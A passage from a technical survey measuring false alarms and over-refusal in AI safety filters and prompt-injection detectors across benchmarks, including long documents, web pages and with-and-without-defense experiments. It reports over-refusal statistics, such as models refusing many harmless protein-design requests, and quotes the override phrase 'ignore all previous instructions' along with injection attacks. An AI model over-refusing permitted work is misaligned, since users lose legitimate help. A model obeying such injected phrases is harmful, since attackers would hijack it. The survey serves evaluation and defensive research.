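A filter that flags "kill" in every context has learned a shortcut from training examples in which the word usually came with harmful intent. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts by revealing XSTest prompts to filters a tenth at a time and recording the score at each step. Many filters' scores jumped from low to near certainty when an alarming fragment appeared. A jump is not necessarily a mistake, since the fragment may be the evidence that matters. Stronger evidence of a shortcut came from a prompt containing the phrase "credit card details", because moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse a filter's decision.

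Lek and colleagues designed a filter, LLaDA-Guard, to take every word into account. It hides some of the words in a prompt and estimates how likely they are, once assuming the prompt is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It then chooses the label that makes the hidden words more likely. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of PHTest's "harmless" prompts, compared with 20% for the largest Qwen3Guard model and 23% for WildGuard.

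Those results fit the idea that considering the whole text reduces false alarms, but other filters had fewer without it. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% and the largest ShieldGemma model 2%. ShieldGemma's rate was low mostly because it flagged very little. Its average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful items caught, was 36 out of 100 on the other test sets, compared with 85 for LLaDA-Guard.

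NotInject gives a more direct test of sensitivity to keywords, since its prompts come in groups with different numbers of trigger words. Lek and colleagues ran general safety filters on it, with these false positive rates:

| Filter | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
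| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each group has only 113 prompts, so 0.9% is a single prompt. Only Granite Guardian's rise, from 2 prompts to 12, is too large to explain by chance. Dedicated injection detectors would probably produce higher rates, because a general safety filter is designed to detect harmful subjects and is less likely to react to a word like "ignore".

Once a test is well known, developers can train for it, deliberately or otherwise. WildGuard flagged about 1% of XSTest in the Alibaba comparison but 23% of PHTest's harmless prompts, although both sets contain innocent questions with violent words. WildGuard's developers knew XSTest well enough to publish a labeled set of answers to its prompts. Shaping their training data to suit XSTest would produce this gap, but the published answers don't prove that they did so.

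Li and colleagues introduced NotInject together with PIGuard, a filter they designed to raise fewer false alarms over trigger words. Yet PIGuard flagged nearly a third of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's test, including "Password updated." Fixing a filter's false alarms on one list of trigger words can leave others that nobody thought to test for.

### Disputed labels

Every false positive rate depends on someone's judgment that the prompts are harmless, and that judgment can change the rate a lot. The version of Arbiter that flagged 4.8% of XSTest also flagged 5.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, but 38.5% of those in AEGIS2.0, a safety dataset from NVIDIA. Islam and colleagues had trained this version on WildGuardMix, the dataset used to develop WildGuard. When they trained Arbiter on AEGIS2.0's examples instead, it flagged 13.5% of the same harmless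 prompts but missed 14% of harmful prompts, up from 8%.

Much of the 38.5% may therefore reflect disagreement about which prompts count as harmful. The WildGuardMix standards might treat a prompt as harmful that the AEGIS2.0 labelers accepted. A filter that learned the WildGuardMix standards would then look overcautious when judged by the AEGIS2.0 labels. A company needs to check the labels against its own policy before it treats such a rate as an error rate.

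Researchers handle doubtful cases in several ways, and each changes the result. Lek and colleagues left out PHTest's "controversial" prompts, which makes the remaining flags easier to defend as errors but leaves out how a filter treats borderline requests. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Lek and colleagues and the Alibaba team both counted that label as unsafe, so the false positive rates for Qwen3Guard apply only to its strictest setting. A service that let controversial prompts through would see fewer false positives.

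Labeling errors matter most for filters that flag the fewest prompts. OR-Bench has 80,000 generated prompts, too many for a person to review carefully, and some of those labeled harmless may deserve a refusal. If 2% did, a perfect filter would flag 2%, about as many as Llama Guard 3 did. A filter that flagged fewer would rank higher even though it missed harmful requests.

### RefusalBench and matched prompts

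*RefusalBench* takes its labels from public databases, which reduces the reliance on personal judgment. Each of its 47 triples applies one protein-design task to three targets. In one triple, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a normal human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin from staphylococcus bacteria. The target's official risk classification determines whether the prompt is labelled harmless, borderline or dual-use (usable for good or bad ends). If a model refuses only some of the three, the target is the likely reason.

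The matching is imperfect. The wording of the three prompts varies slightly, and the toxin prompt uses the term "select agent" for its target, which is the US legal term for dangerous pathogens and toxins. A simple keyword filter could distinguish that prompt from its harmless counterpart.

In May 2026, the researchers ran all 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models, with a short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows seven of the models.

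| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

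The overall refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. Kimi had the highest rate, but it refused nearly everything, harmless or not, so its refusals are almost useless for judging a prompt's risk. Grok came seventh by overall rate but had the highest Youden's J, 0.79 against Kimi's 0.04, because it refused most of the dual-use prompts and hardly any of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had a far lower J than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them harmless, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had usually refused.

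J also has a problem here because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though these prompts are framed as legitimate research and a protein that binds to a toxin might treat poisoning. The researchers therefore wrote 15 more prompts that ask for help making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. When these are used as the harmful group, Grok still ranks first, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth to second because it refused 96% of them. Gemini had answered most of the dual-use prompts at least in part, which is a failure only if one thinks those prompts should be refused.

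### Partial answers and automated judges

Some harmless prompts get a less helpful answer rather than a refusal. *RefusalBench* sorts answers into five levels: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (such as answering a narrower question), direct refusal, and no meaningful response. On the harmless prompts, the models refused 20% of the time and gave a hedged or incomplete answer about another 18% of the time. Counting only refusals would therefore miss nearly half of the cases in which a researcher with a harmless request got less than a full answer.

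Safety measures did not cause all of these shortfalls. On the dual-use prompts, nine of 18 leading models refused less than half the time but gave partial answers at least 10% of the time. Only 32% of those partial answers cited a safety concern. The rest may reflect the limits of what the models know, or a tendency to add caveats. Partial answers also vary widely in usefulness, from a complete method with a disclaimer to a polite change of subject, and the five levels do not capture the difference.

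Sorting more than 13,000 answers by hand would take months, so the researchers had three language models label each answer and took the majority label. The models agreed well, with an average score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. When all three gave different labels, the labels were nearly always kinds of refusal or non-response. A simpler program that searched for refusal phrases gave the same yes/no result as the three models for 97% of a sample of 150 answers, but it missed four hedged refusals.

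A follow-up test with a different panel overstated refusals. One new judge labeled 58% of the answers it read as non-responsive, although many were long and technical. This judge had an outsized influence because the panel settled three-way ties in favor of the most restrictive label. DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93% of prompts when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), but the figure fell to 15% once the researchers stopped counting "non-responsive" as refusal. They caught the error by reading the answers, and would have missed it if they had looked only at the final percentages.

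Inconsistent definitions can have a similar effect even when the judge is accurate. In different places, *RefusalBench* defines refusal as direct plus indirect refusals, as direct refusals plus non-responses, and as all three together. The choice hardly matters for most models, but the paper reports DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on harmless prompts as 0.4% in one place and 11.9% in another, probably because of how it counts non-responses.

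Automated judges raise a different problem when the defense rewrites prompts. Lek and colleagues used LLaDA-Guard to replace the words that made a prompt look unsafe, and counted a success when Qwen3Guard accepted the new prompt. By this measure, LLaDA-Guard converted 61% of prompts. It changed one request for the best ways to bring about the end of the world into a request for the best ways to understand the concept of the universe. This complete change of subject counted as a success because Qwen3Guard checked only whether the new prompt was safe. Later experiments on rewriting measure what happens to the answers.

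### Filter or model?

Refusals in *RefusalBench* cluster strongly by provider. The four Claude models refused 43.8% of harmless prompts, and the other models refused 12.9%. Adjusted for task and risk level, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest. The 95% interval, which accounts for the small number of models, is wide, from 5.7 to 78. The country where a company is based had no detectable effect, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

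The researchers attribute the difference to Anthropic's access path, meaning everything between the user's request and the reply, including the model, any hidden instructions and any filters. They suspect that filters cause much of it, because 99.8% of Claude's refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy", which they take as a sign of a few standard refusal messages. But the scoring program automatically gave that code to any reply marked as filtered, without showing the reply to the judges. The uniform code is therefore partly a result of the scoring rule, which makes it weaker evidence.

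The filter marker is better evidence. In the follow-up test, the great majority of Claude's refusals were marked as filtered content, with no answer for the judges to read. But if the marker comes from the shared "refusal" label in Claude's API, it does not distinguish a classifier's blocks from the model's own refusals.

The follow-up test also varied the system prompt, on 36 of the prompts and five of the models. An instruction to refuse whenever in doubt raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from almost zero to 87%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 81%, the same as with no system prompt. The researchers see this as a sign of a filter that works independently of the model. But both Claude models in the test already refused all of the borderline and dual-use prompts, so a stricter instruction could not have raised the rate there. The more informative result is that the rate did not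 fall when the system prompt described the user as a qualified researcher.

Refusal counts had more room to change on the harmless prompts. There were 12 of these, each tried five times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25 of the 60 trials in each of three conditions. Across the two Claude models, nine of the ten counts are multiples of five. This pattern would appear if something blocked each prompt either every time or never, as a classifier with a fixed threshold would. A model that generates its answers with some randomness would more often refuse a prompt in two or three of the five trials, although a firmly trained model could be just as consistent as a classifier.

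Two results leave it unclear whether a filter or the model's own training caused the refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 42% to 62% when the system prompt described the user as a qualified biomedical researcher. A filter could still explain this increase, because Anthropic's filters also read the system prompt, and the added mention of biomedical research may have pushed some requests over the threshold. With harmless human targets, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. This difference rules out a filter that reacts only to the names of dangerous organisms, but either a good classifier or the model's own training could produce it.

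A filter probably produced many of the Claude refusals, but the evidence cannot show how many. *RefusalBench* measures the total over-refusal that a biologist would have encountered in May 2026. Measuring how much the filters added to Claude Opus 4.7's 76.6% refusal rate would require running the same harmless prompts through the same model with the filters switched off, which only Anthropic can do.

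## Tests with long harmless documents

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports that prompts average about 8 words in XSTest and 17 in OR-Bench. The drug leaflet that the nurse pastes into a chatbot may have several thousand words. A filter that rarely flags short questions may behave differently on a document that long.

### Why length matters

Most filters are trained on short texts, so a long document is unlike anything in their training data. Many can also process only a limited amount at once, often 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. A developer can give the filter only the beginning of the document, which prevents false alarms about the later pages but also misses any attack there. Or the developer can split the document into segments and flag all of it if the filter flags any one. The small chance of a false alarm on each segment then compounds across the document, as explained in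 the section on probability theory.

Long documents are also more likely to contain text that looks dangerous. A security manual may quote an attack to warn about it, and a leaflet may list lethal doses, though neither contains a harmful request.

Length can also reduce false alarms. If a filter judges a whole document at once, a few alarming words affect the result less when thousands of ordinary words surround them.

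### Adding neutral text

Chen and colleagues took prompts and model answers from 17 benchmarks, which already labeled them harmful or harmless. They placed each item inside Wikipedia text, at eight total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words, and tested 15 filter configurations. The table shows six of these configurations.

| Filter | Harmless items flagged, 256 words | Harmless items flagged, 32,768 words | Harmful items caught, 256 words | Harmful items caught, 32,768 words |
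|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 4.3% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.9% | 1.8% | 66% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 15.3% | 4.8% | 88% | 33% |
| WildGuard | 16.3% | 43.1% | 86% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 18.9% | 20.1% | 84% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 32.8% | 22.2% | 92% | 50% |

Across all 15 configurations, the average false positive rate was 13.3% at the shortest length and 12.0% at the longest. The average changed little because the rate fell in some configurations and rose in others. It fell in eleven, from an average of 13.0% to 5.1%. These eleven also missed many more harmful items in the longest texts, so the padding had made them more likely to call any text safe rather than better at recognizing harmless text.

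The other four flagged more harmless items, mainly because they often failed to give a usable verdict. With documents of 32,768 words, the scoring program could not interpret 40% of WildGuard's outputs, and Chen and colleagues counted each of these as an error. When a filter gives no clear answer, a service might block the document or let it through, so a real user would not necessarily get a refusal.

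These tests probably underestimate false alarms on real documents. The researchers removed every Wikipedia passage that any filter in a group flagged, so the padding added length but very little text that looked dangerous.

Cutting the text into segments restored much of the lost detection but also produced more false positives. In a test of six filters, each filter first checked the whole text and, if it found nothing, usually checked it again in segments of 64 to 512 words. The average F1 score rose from 65 to 82, while the false positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. The same six filters had flagged about 15% of harmless items in 256-word texts, so segmenting did more than undo the effect of length. Each segment gives a filter another chance to flag harmless text by mistake, and some harmless passages may look more harmful out of context.

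Chen and colleagues drew separate items for each length, so differences between the items could explain a little of the change. A paired test avoids this problem. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) built one called LC-Inj-SQuAD from short reading-comprehension items, each with a question and a paragraph containing the answer. A language model found the sentence with the answer and expanded the text on either side of it, staying on topic without giving the answer away. Of 900 items, 694 passed the checks, and these averaged 4,032 words.

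The short and long versions of an item have the same question, answer and key sentence, so if a defense does worse on the long versions, the added text must be responsible. The topic also stays the same, but the added text introduces new facts and a language model's writing style as well as length.

Phan and colleagues used the long versions mostly to test attacks. Their defense, MINE, keeps the passages most relevant to the question and deletes the rest, a kind of filtering that the next section covers. On the short items with no attacks, Llama 3.1 70B answered 92.51% of questions correctly without MINE and 92.22% with it, a difference of two questions. For long documents with no attacks, they report only the response time, 0.78 seconds with MINE.

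When the documents contained attacks, accuracy with MINE was 91.9% on the short versions and 89.3% on the long ones, and fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded on either. Accuracy may have been lower on the long versions because MINE deleted text that the model needed, or because the model is less accurate on long documents even without MINE. To tell which, the researchers would need to measure accuracy on the clean long documents with and without MINE.

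### Papers, résumés, emails and code

Padding a question with random Wikipedia text makes length easy to control, but few real prompts look like this. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection detectors on research papers, résumés, email threads and code changes, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. They generated 100 documents of each kind with a language model and also collected real ones, including rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron. They ran the detectors on each document with and without an injected instruction that claimed to come from someone in authority.

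The table gives results on real documents for five of the nine detectors. The first figure in each cell is the share of clean documents flagged, and the second is the share of attacks missed.

| Detector | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0% / 42% | 0% / 74% | 0% / 67% | 0% / 18% |
| Prompt Guard | 2% / 56% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 53% / 9% | 27% / 0% | 31% / 50% | 17% / 30% |
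| Prompt Guard 2 | 68% / 0% | 49% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 46% / 0% |
| DataSentinel | 100% / 0% | 94% / 0% | 85% / 7% | 63% / 0% |

The remaining four were even less useful. Two flagged every clean document, and two flagged no documents, with or without an attack. The results can't show whether those last two processed the injected text and failed to flag it, or never processed it because it fell outside their input limit.

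PIShield raised no false alarms on the 400 generated documents either. By the rule of three, its actual false positive rate on documents like these is probably below 0.75%. That would suit a company that wants few interruptions, but PIShield missed too many attacks to be the only protection.

A filter's results on short documents may not predict its results on long ones. In the AgentDojo test described earlier, Prompt Guard flagged 32% of harmless tool outputs, many of them very short. It flagged almost none of these much longer documents. The two tests also differ in subject and format, so the drop may have several causes.

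Liu and colleagues also split documents into segments of different sizes and flagged a document if the detector flagged any segment. With smaller segments, the detectors missed fewer attacks but flagged many more clean documents. Larger segments had the opposite effect, and no size gave any detector a good balance. This agrees with the result from padded Wikipedia text, even though these detectors look for injected instructions and the earlier filters look for harmful content.

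To isolate the effect of length, the researchers ran an attack on three versions of the same paper: the abstract alone, the abstract with two more sections, and the full text. The attack success rate against one model trained to resist injections rose from 0% to 78%. But this test covered defenses that try to prevent attacks from working, and did not measure false positives. Running the detectors on the same three versions without the attack would show how false positives change as a real document gets longer.

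### Web pages

Web pages are difficult for injection detectors because they contain many harmless instructions, such as button labels and help text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, assembled 38,675 pairs of pages, most of them based on pages where a browser agent had encountered a real injection. Each pair consists of a page with an injection and the same page without it, so a detector can't do well just by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of website.

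The researchers tested detectors on 9,175 of these pairs in several formats, including HTML (the code behind a page), Markdown (mostly plain text with simple formatting), and accessibility trees (the structured outlines that screen readers use). The table shows the share of clean pages that each of eight detectors flagged.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.35% | 7.40% | 5.77% |
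| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.03% | 3.77% | 4.84% |
| Jev 1.13 | 13.74% | 12.21% | 12.06% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.32% | 15.10% | 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.99% | 21.21% | 19.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.32% | 20.98% | 27.64% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30.34% | 14.84% | 34.95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.92% | 68.66% | 71.10% |

Several of the strongest general models flagged between 12% and 28% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer, but it missed about a fifth of the attacks in HTML, while GPT-6 Astra missed less than 4%. The benchmark's detection instructions probably account for some of the false alarms. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 when checking that the clean pages were harmless, yet it flagged at least a fifth of them when it followed those instructions.

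Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, on other pairs from the same benchmark, which gives it an advantage over the general models. Its results may be worse on pages from elsewhere. It scores a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and keeps the highest score, so a single window above the threshold is enough to flag the whole page.

This is the same rule that caused so many false alarms in the segmenting tests, but the researchers chose BrowseSafe-Guard's threshold using whole-page scores, so it already allows for the many chances of error on a typical page. With a stricter threshold, the false positive rate fell to between 0.83% and 1.24% in the three formats, and F1 fell by less than three points. Segmenting therefore doesn't have to produce a high average false positive rate, although a single threshold may still wrongly flag very long pages more often than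 short ones.

The format affected the ranking of the detectors as well as their error rates. GPT-5.5 had a higher F1 score than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but a lower one in the other two formats. GPT-OSS flagged twice as many clean pages as GPT-6 Astra in HTML and about the same number in Markdown. A developer who compares detectors only on HTML may therefore choose the wrong one for Markdown.

Converting a page to another format also changes its length. About 12% of the HTML pages were too long for Jev to process, compared with 0.1% of the Markdown versions, which the researchers had cut to 40,000 characters. The published rates exclude these pages. If a service blocked them all, and clean pages were too long as often as attacked ones, Jev's false positive rate on HTML would be about 24% instead of 14%. Length is still unlikely to explain most of the differences between formats, since BrowseSafe-Guard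 had its lowest false positive rate on HTML.

A detector may also refuse to classify a document. Claude Fable 5.1 refused for 18% of the clean HTML pages. Its false positive rate was 6.5% on the pages it classified, but 23.6% if every refusal counts as a flag.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of a browser agent. The detector blocked 6.9% of clean pages, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. Almost every false alarm therefore appears to have prevented the agent from completing a task.

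### Documents that quote attacks

A document that explains attacks often has to reproduce them. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) tested detectors on harmless security documents, including white papers, solutions to hacking competitions, and reports by people who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Corll reports 2,386 documents but gives the same number for a different, earlier test set, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

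A simple classifier and Prompt Guard 2 both flagged the security documents about four times as often as the 276 harmless items in Corll's main test set. The simple classifier flagged 51.9% of the security documents and 11% of the main set, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3% and 5%. Raising the simple classifier's threshold reduced its rate on the security documents to 12.3%, which is still too high for most services.

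The simple classifier looks for thousands of short strings of characters and adds up the weights of those it finds. A quoted attack therefore adds as much to the score as a real one. Length could also affect the score, because a longer document contains more distinct strings. Corll doesn't give the lengths of the documents, and all of them concern security, so the test can't show how much of the increase comes from the quotations.

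The same kind of error occurs in short text. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a general safety filter, found that an opening such as "ignore all previous instructions" triggered a flag even when the request that followed was harmless. The paper also considers many of the filter's apparent false alarms to be correct flags on mislabeled benchmark examples. Long documents make disputes over labels more likely, since one doubtful paragraph can change the label of a whole document.

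### Separating length, wording and subject

A filter may flag a long harmless document because of its length, its wording or its subject, and these causes are easy to confuse because they often occur together. A long toxicology leaflet contains more alarming words than a short one, and nearly all of it concerns poisons. The right remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is length, the filter may need a different threshold or a different way of dividing documents into segments. If the filter reacts to certain words, its developer can train it on harmless documents that quote them. If it reacts to the whole subject, the company may have to decide which users should be able to discuss it.

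Earlier tests vary some of these factors. NotInject varies the number of trigger words, but only in short prompts. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varies the length of a text separately from the share that is harmful, to measure how well models detect the harmful parts. The same approach would work for measuring false alarms.

Suppose researchers start with several hundred harmless questions, including the nurse's question about the signs of an overdose. They could test each question in five versions:

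| Version | What it adds to the question |
|---|---|
| Question alone | Nothing |
| With neutral text | Length |
| With mild text on the same subject | Length and more of the subject |
| With neutral text and five quoted dangerous passages | Length and a fixed amount of suspicious wording |
| With neutral text and one quoted passage every 500 words | Length and suspicious wording that increases with it |

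Each padded version would come in several lengths, such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 words. Comparing the question alone with the neutral versions shows the effect of length. Comparing versions of equal length shows the effect of the subject or the quotations. The last two rows help to separate the effect of the number of suspicious passages from the effect of their density, since one row keeps the number fixed as the text grows and the other keeps the density fixed.

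Suppose a filter flags 2% of the questions when sent alone, 2% when sent with 16,000 words of neutral text, and 15% when that text includes five quotations. Length by itself would have little effect, and the quotations would be the main problem. If the rate with five quotations were much higher in 1,000 words of text than in 16,000, their density would matter as well.

The researchers would need to vary where the question and the quotations appear. In the LongGuard tests, Chen and colleagues found that filters detected harmful items more easily at the beginning or end of a text than in the middle, with a gap of up to 31 percentage points for prompts. The researchers also should not remove padding just because the filters flag it, since that would hide some of the errors they want to measure.

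Evaluators should also run every version of the test on the main model alone, to measure how much helpfulness is lost because of the filter. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that adding padding changed how often AI agents refused requests, in ways that were hard to predict and differed between models.

Researchers would need about 1,100 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 2% to 4% at the 5% significance level, if each version used different questions. Using the same questions for every version should reduce that number, because the comparison then depends only on the questions where the filter's decision changes.

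Chen and colleagues may already have some of the necessary data. They padded each item once with random Wikipedia text and once with text on a similar topic, which corresponds roughly to the second and third rows of the table. Similar text made harmful items slightly easier to detect, by 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points on average. They report this comparison only for harmful items, but their 12,800 harmless samples come in both forms, so they could calculate the effect on false alarms without another test.

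In the last two rows, Corll tested documents that quote attacks but did not control their length, while the LongGuard tests controlled length but used padding with nothing alarming in it. The biggest gap is that none of these studies measured how often a filter flags the same harmless request when quoted dangerous text and length are varied separately. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a test set containing long harmless documents, such as incident summaries and operational reports, which researchers could use as realistic padding.

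## Experiments that run the same task with and without a defense

Researchers who control a whole system can directly measure how much a defense reduces helpfulness by running the same tasks with and without it. The comparison can reveal worse answers and unfinished tasks as well as extra refusals.

### Keeping everything else the same

A paired experiment keeps the model, tasks, settings and grading method the same in both runs and changes only the defense. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured defenses for AI agents that store memories of earlier conversations. An earlier version of the study added a filter that drops untrustworthy memories, but also changed the model that answered the questions. Accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points. When Bhowmik ran the second model without the filter, the change of model alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, about two-thirds of the original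 drop. The remaining 1.5 points were too few to distinguish from zero.

Borrowing the undefended result from another study causes a similar problem. According to Bhowmik, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69.0% of tasks without a defense in the original evaluation of AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, that it completed 81.4% without a defense and 79.4% with their filter. The filter therefore lowered the completion rate by two points in their experiment, but comparing its result with the older figure would suggest an improvement of about ten points.

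A defense can also affect how the grader scores answers. *D-Judge* (2026) tested a defense that rewrites a model's answers in a way that changes how other models judge them. With the defense, the average score on MT-Bench, where a judge model grades each answer, fell from 8.99 to 8.34. The researchers suspected that the defense had affected the judge as well as the answers, so they added IFEval, which measures how well answers follow instructions without using a judge model. The defended model did almost as well on IFEval as the undefended one. Part of the MT-Bench loss may therefore come from the judge, although IFEval would not detect an answer that follows its instructions but explains things badly.

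Results also vary by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs even when its randomness setting is zero. One of the defenses in Bhowmik's study never blocked anything, yet with it the agent answered three more of one conversation's 33 questions correctly, a gain of 9 percentage points. Running the undefended system twice is another way to check how much results vary by chance.

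### Counting the answers that change

Suppose the nurse's hospital tries a paraphrasing defense on 200 medical questions with known answers. These invented results count every question once:

| | Right with the defense | Wrong with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 140 | 12 |
| Wrong without it | 3 | 45 |

Accuracy falls from 76% (152 questions) to 71.5% (143 questions). The change is the number of answers that turned right minus the number that turned wrong, divided by the total:

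(3 − 12) / 200 = −4.5 percentage points

If the hospital had used two separate sets of 200 questions, a gap at least this large would appear about 31% of the time by chance, so it would be weak evidence of harm. Using the same questions in both runs makes the test more sensitive because it removes differences in question difficulty.

McNemar's test uses only the 15 questions where the result changed. If the defense had no effect on accuracy, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is

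2 × [C(15,0) + C(15,1) + C(15,2) + C(15,3)] / 2¹⁵ ≈ 3.5%

where C(15,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 15 changes. The loss is therefore unlikely to be chance, though its size is uncertain. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 8.2 points.

When many answers change, researchers can use an approximation: if b answers turn wrong and c turn right, they calculate (b − c)² / (b + c) and treat a value above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this approximation to compare how well models solve the same 164 programming problems under different instructions. The exact calculation is safer for small counts, and a small test can be enough when nearly all the changes go one way. In a worked example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes 8 of 20 tasks and breaks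 1. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

A researcher who only wants to know whether a defense makes answers worse can count the chance of an uneven split in that direction alone, which halves the 3.5% to 1.8%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes this one-sided test for detecting small losses when developers alter a model to run more cheaply, and the same reasoning applies to defenses. The researcher has to choose the direction before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards would make chance differences look more convincing than they are.

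The four counts also show changes that cancel out. If 40 answers turn wrong and 40 turn right, accuracy stays the same, but 40 users are worse off. Some of those changes would also appear between two undefended runs, which is another reason to do a second undefended run.

### Checking whether a rewrite kept the meaning

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports an early measurement of how much rewriting prompts reduces helpfulness. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt before an open model answered it. On Vicuna, one of these models, an attack that adds gibberish to a harmful request succeeded 79% of the time without paraphrasing and 5% with it, the same rate as for harmful requests without the gibberish.

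Jain and colleagues then paraphrased the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model. Among three open models, performance fell by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and by about 15% on Guanaco. Part of the loss may have come from GPT-3.5 occasionally answering a prompt instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as if the user had written it, and thanked the user for the information. They also limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, so the nurse's leaflet would have lost nearly all its content.

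They also tested retokenization, which keeps every letter of a prompt but changes how the software divides it into tokens, such as by splitting "studying" into "study" and "ing". On Vicuna, this cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 52%. The AlpacaEval judge preferred Vicuna's answers to the reference model's 54.4% of the time without retokenization and 47.6% with it. For Guanaco, the share fell from 53.2% to 48.9%. The two versions of a prompt look the same to a person, so comparing prompts before and after rewriting is not enough to detect a loss of helpfulness.

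Comparing the rewritten prompt with the original is still worth doing, because it can show why an answer got worse. A simple program can check that numbers, units, names and words such as "not" remain after the rewrite. This would catch a paraphrase of the nurse's question that dropped "per kilogram". An overall similarity score might miss the omission, since nearly every other word would still match.

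Detecting other changes of meaning requires a reader. One method is to show a person only the rewritten prompt, ask what the user wants, and compare that person's answer with the original request. This would quickly reveal that LLaDA-Guard's rewrite changed the meaning of the request about ending the world. A language model could do the same for thousands of prompts, with people checking a sample.

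Graders should see the original prompt, because a grader who sees only the rewritten one may give full marks to an answer that doesn't address what the user asked. Questions with known answers avoid much of this problem, since the correct answer stays the same however the defense rewords the question.

### USEBench

Mai and colleagues applied the with-and-without design to seven defenses and seven models, all now old. Their benchmark, USEBench, takes its 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. The model must analyze every option and then answer in a fixed format. USEBench measures refusals with 500 harmless-looking prompts from PHTest, half labeled "harmless" and half "controversial". Mai and colleagues ran each test three times and combined accuracy, refusals and attack success into the USEIndex score, which a later section covers.

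The table covers four of the seven defenses. It omits two that retrain the model, because they are neither filters nor rewriters, and the perplexity filter, because it changed neither accuracy nor refusals on any model. SmoothLLM is the random-perturbation defense, a self-reminder is an instruction to behave responsibly, and the tuned suffix is text that a program optimized to make models refuse harmful requests. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on the exam questions, and the second is the share of harmless-looking prompts refused.

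| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Self-reminder | Tuned suffix | Sample refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 31% / 46% | 31% / 60% | 30% / 76% | 2% / 47% | 3% / 91% |
| Llama 3 | 66% / 19% | 65% / 36% | 64% / 76% | 58% / 58% | 64% / 75% |
| Vicuna | 48% / 11% | 47% / 29% | 48% / 38% | 50% / 35% | 48% / 26% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 18% / 7% | 18% / 10% | 16% / 22% | 18% / 10% | 11% / 12% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 54% / 5% | 54% / 8% | 52% / 10% | 55% / 13% | 58% / 11% |
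| GPT-3.5 | 65% / 8% | 65% / 15% | 66% / 38% | 46% / 39% | 58% / 36% |
| GPT-4 | 77% / 9% | 77% / 12% | 82% / 22% | 80% / 6% | 82% / 13% |

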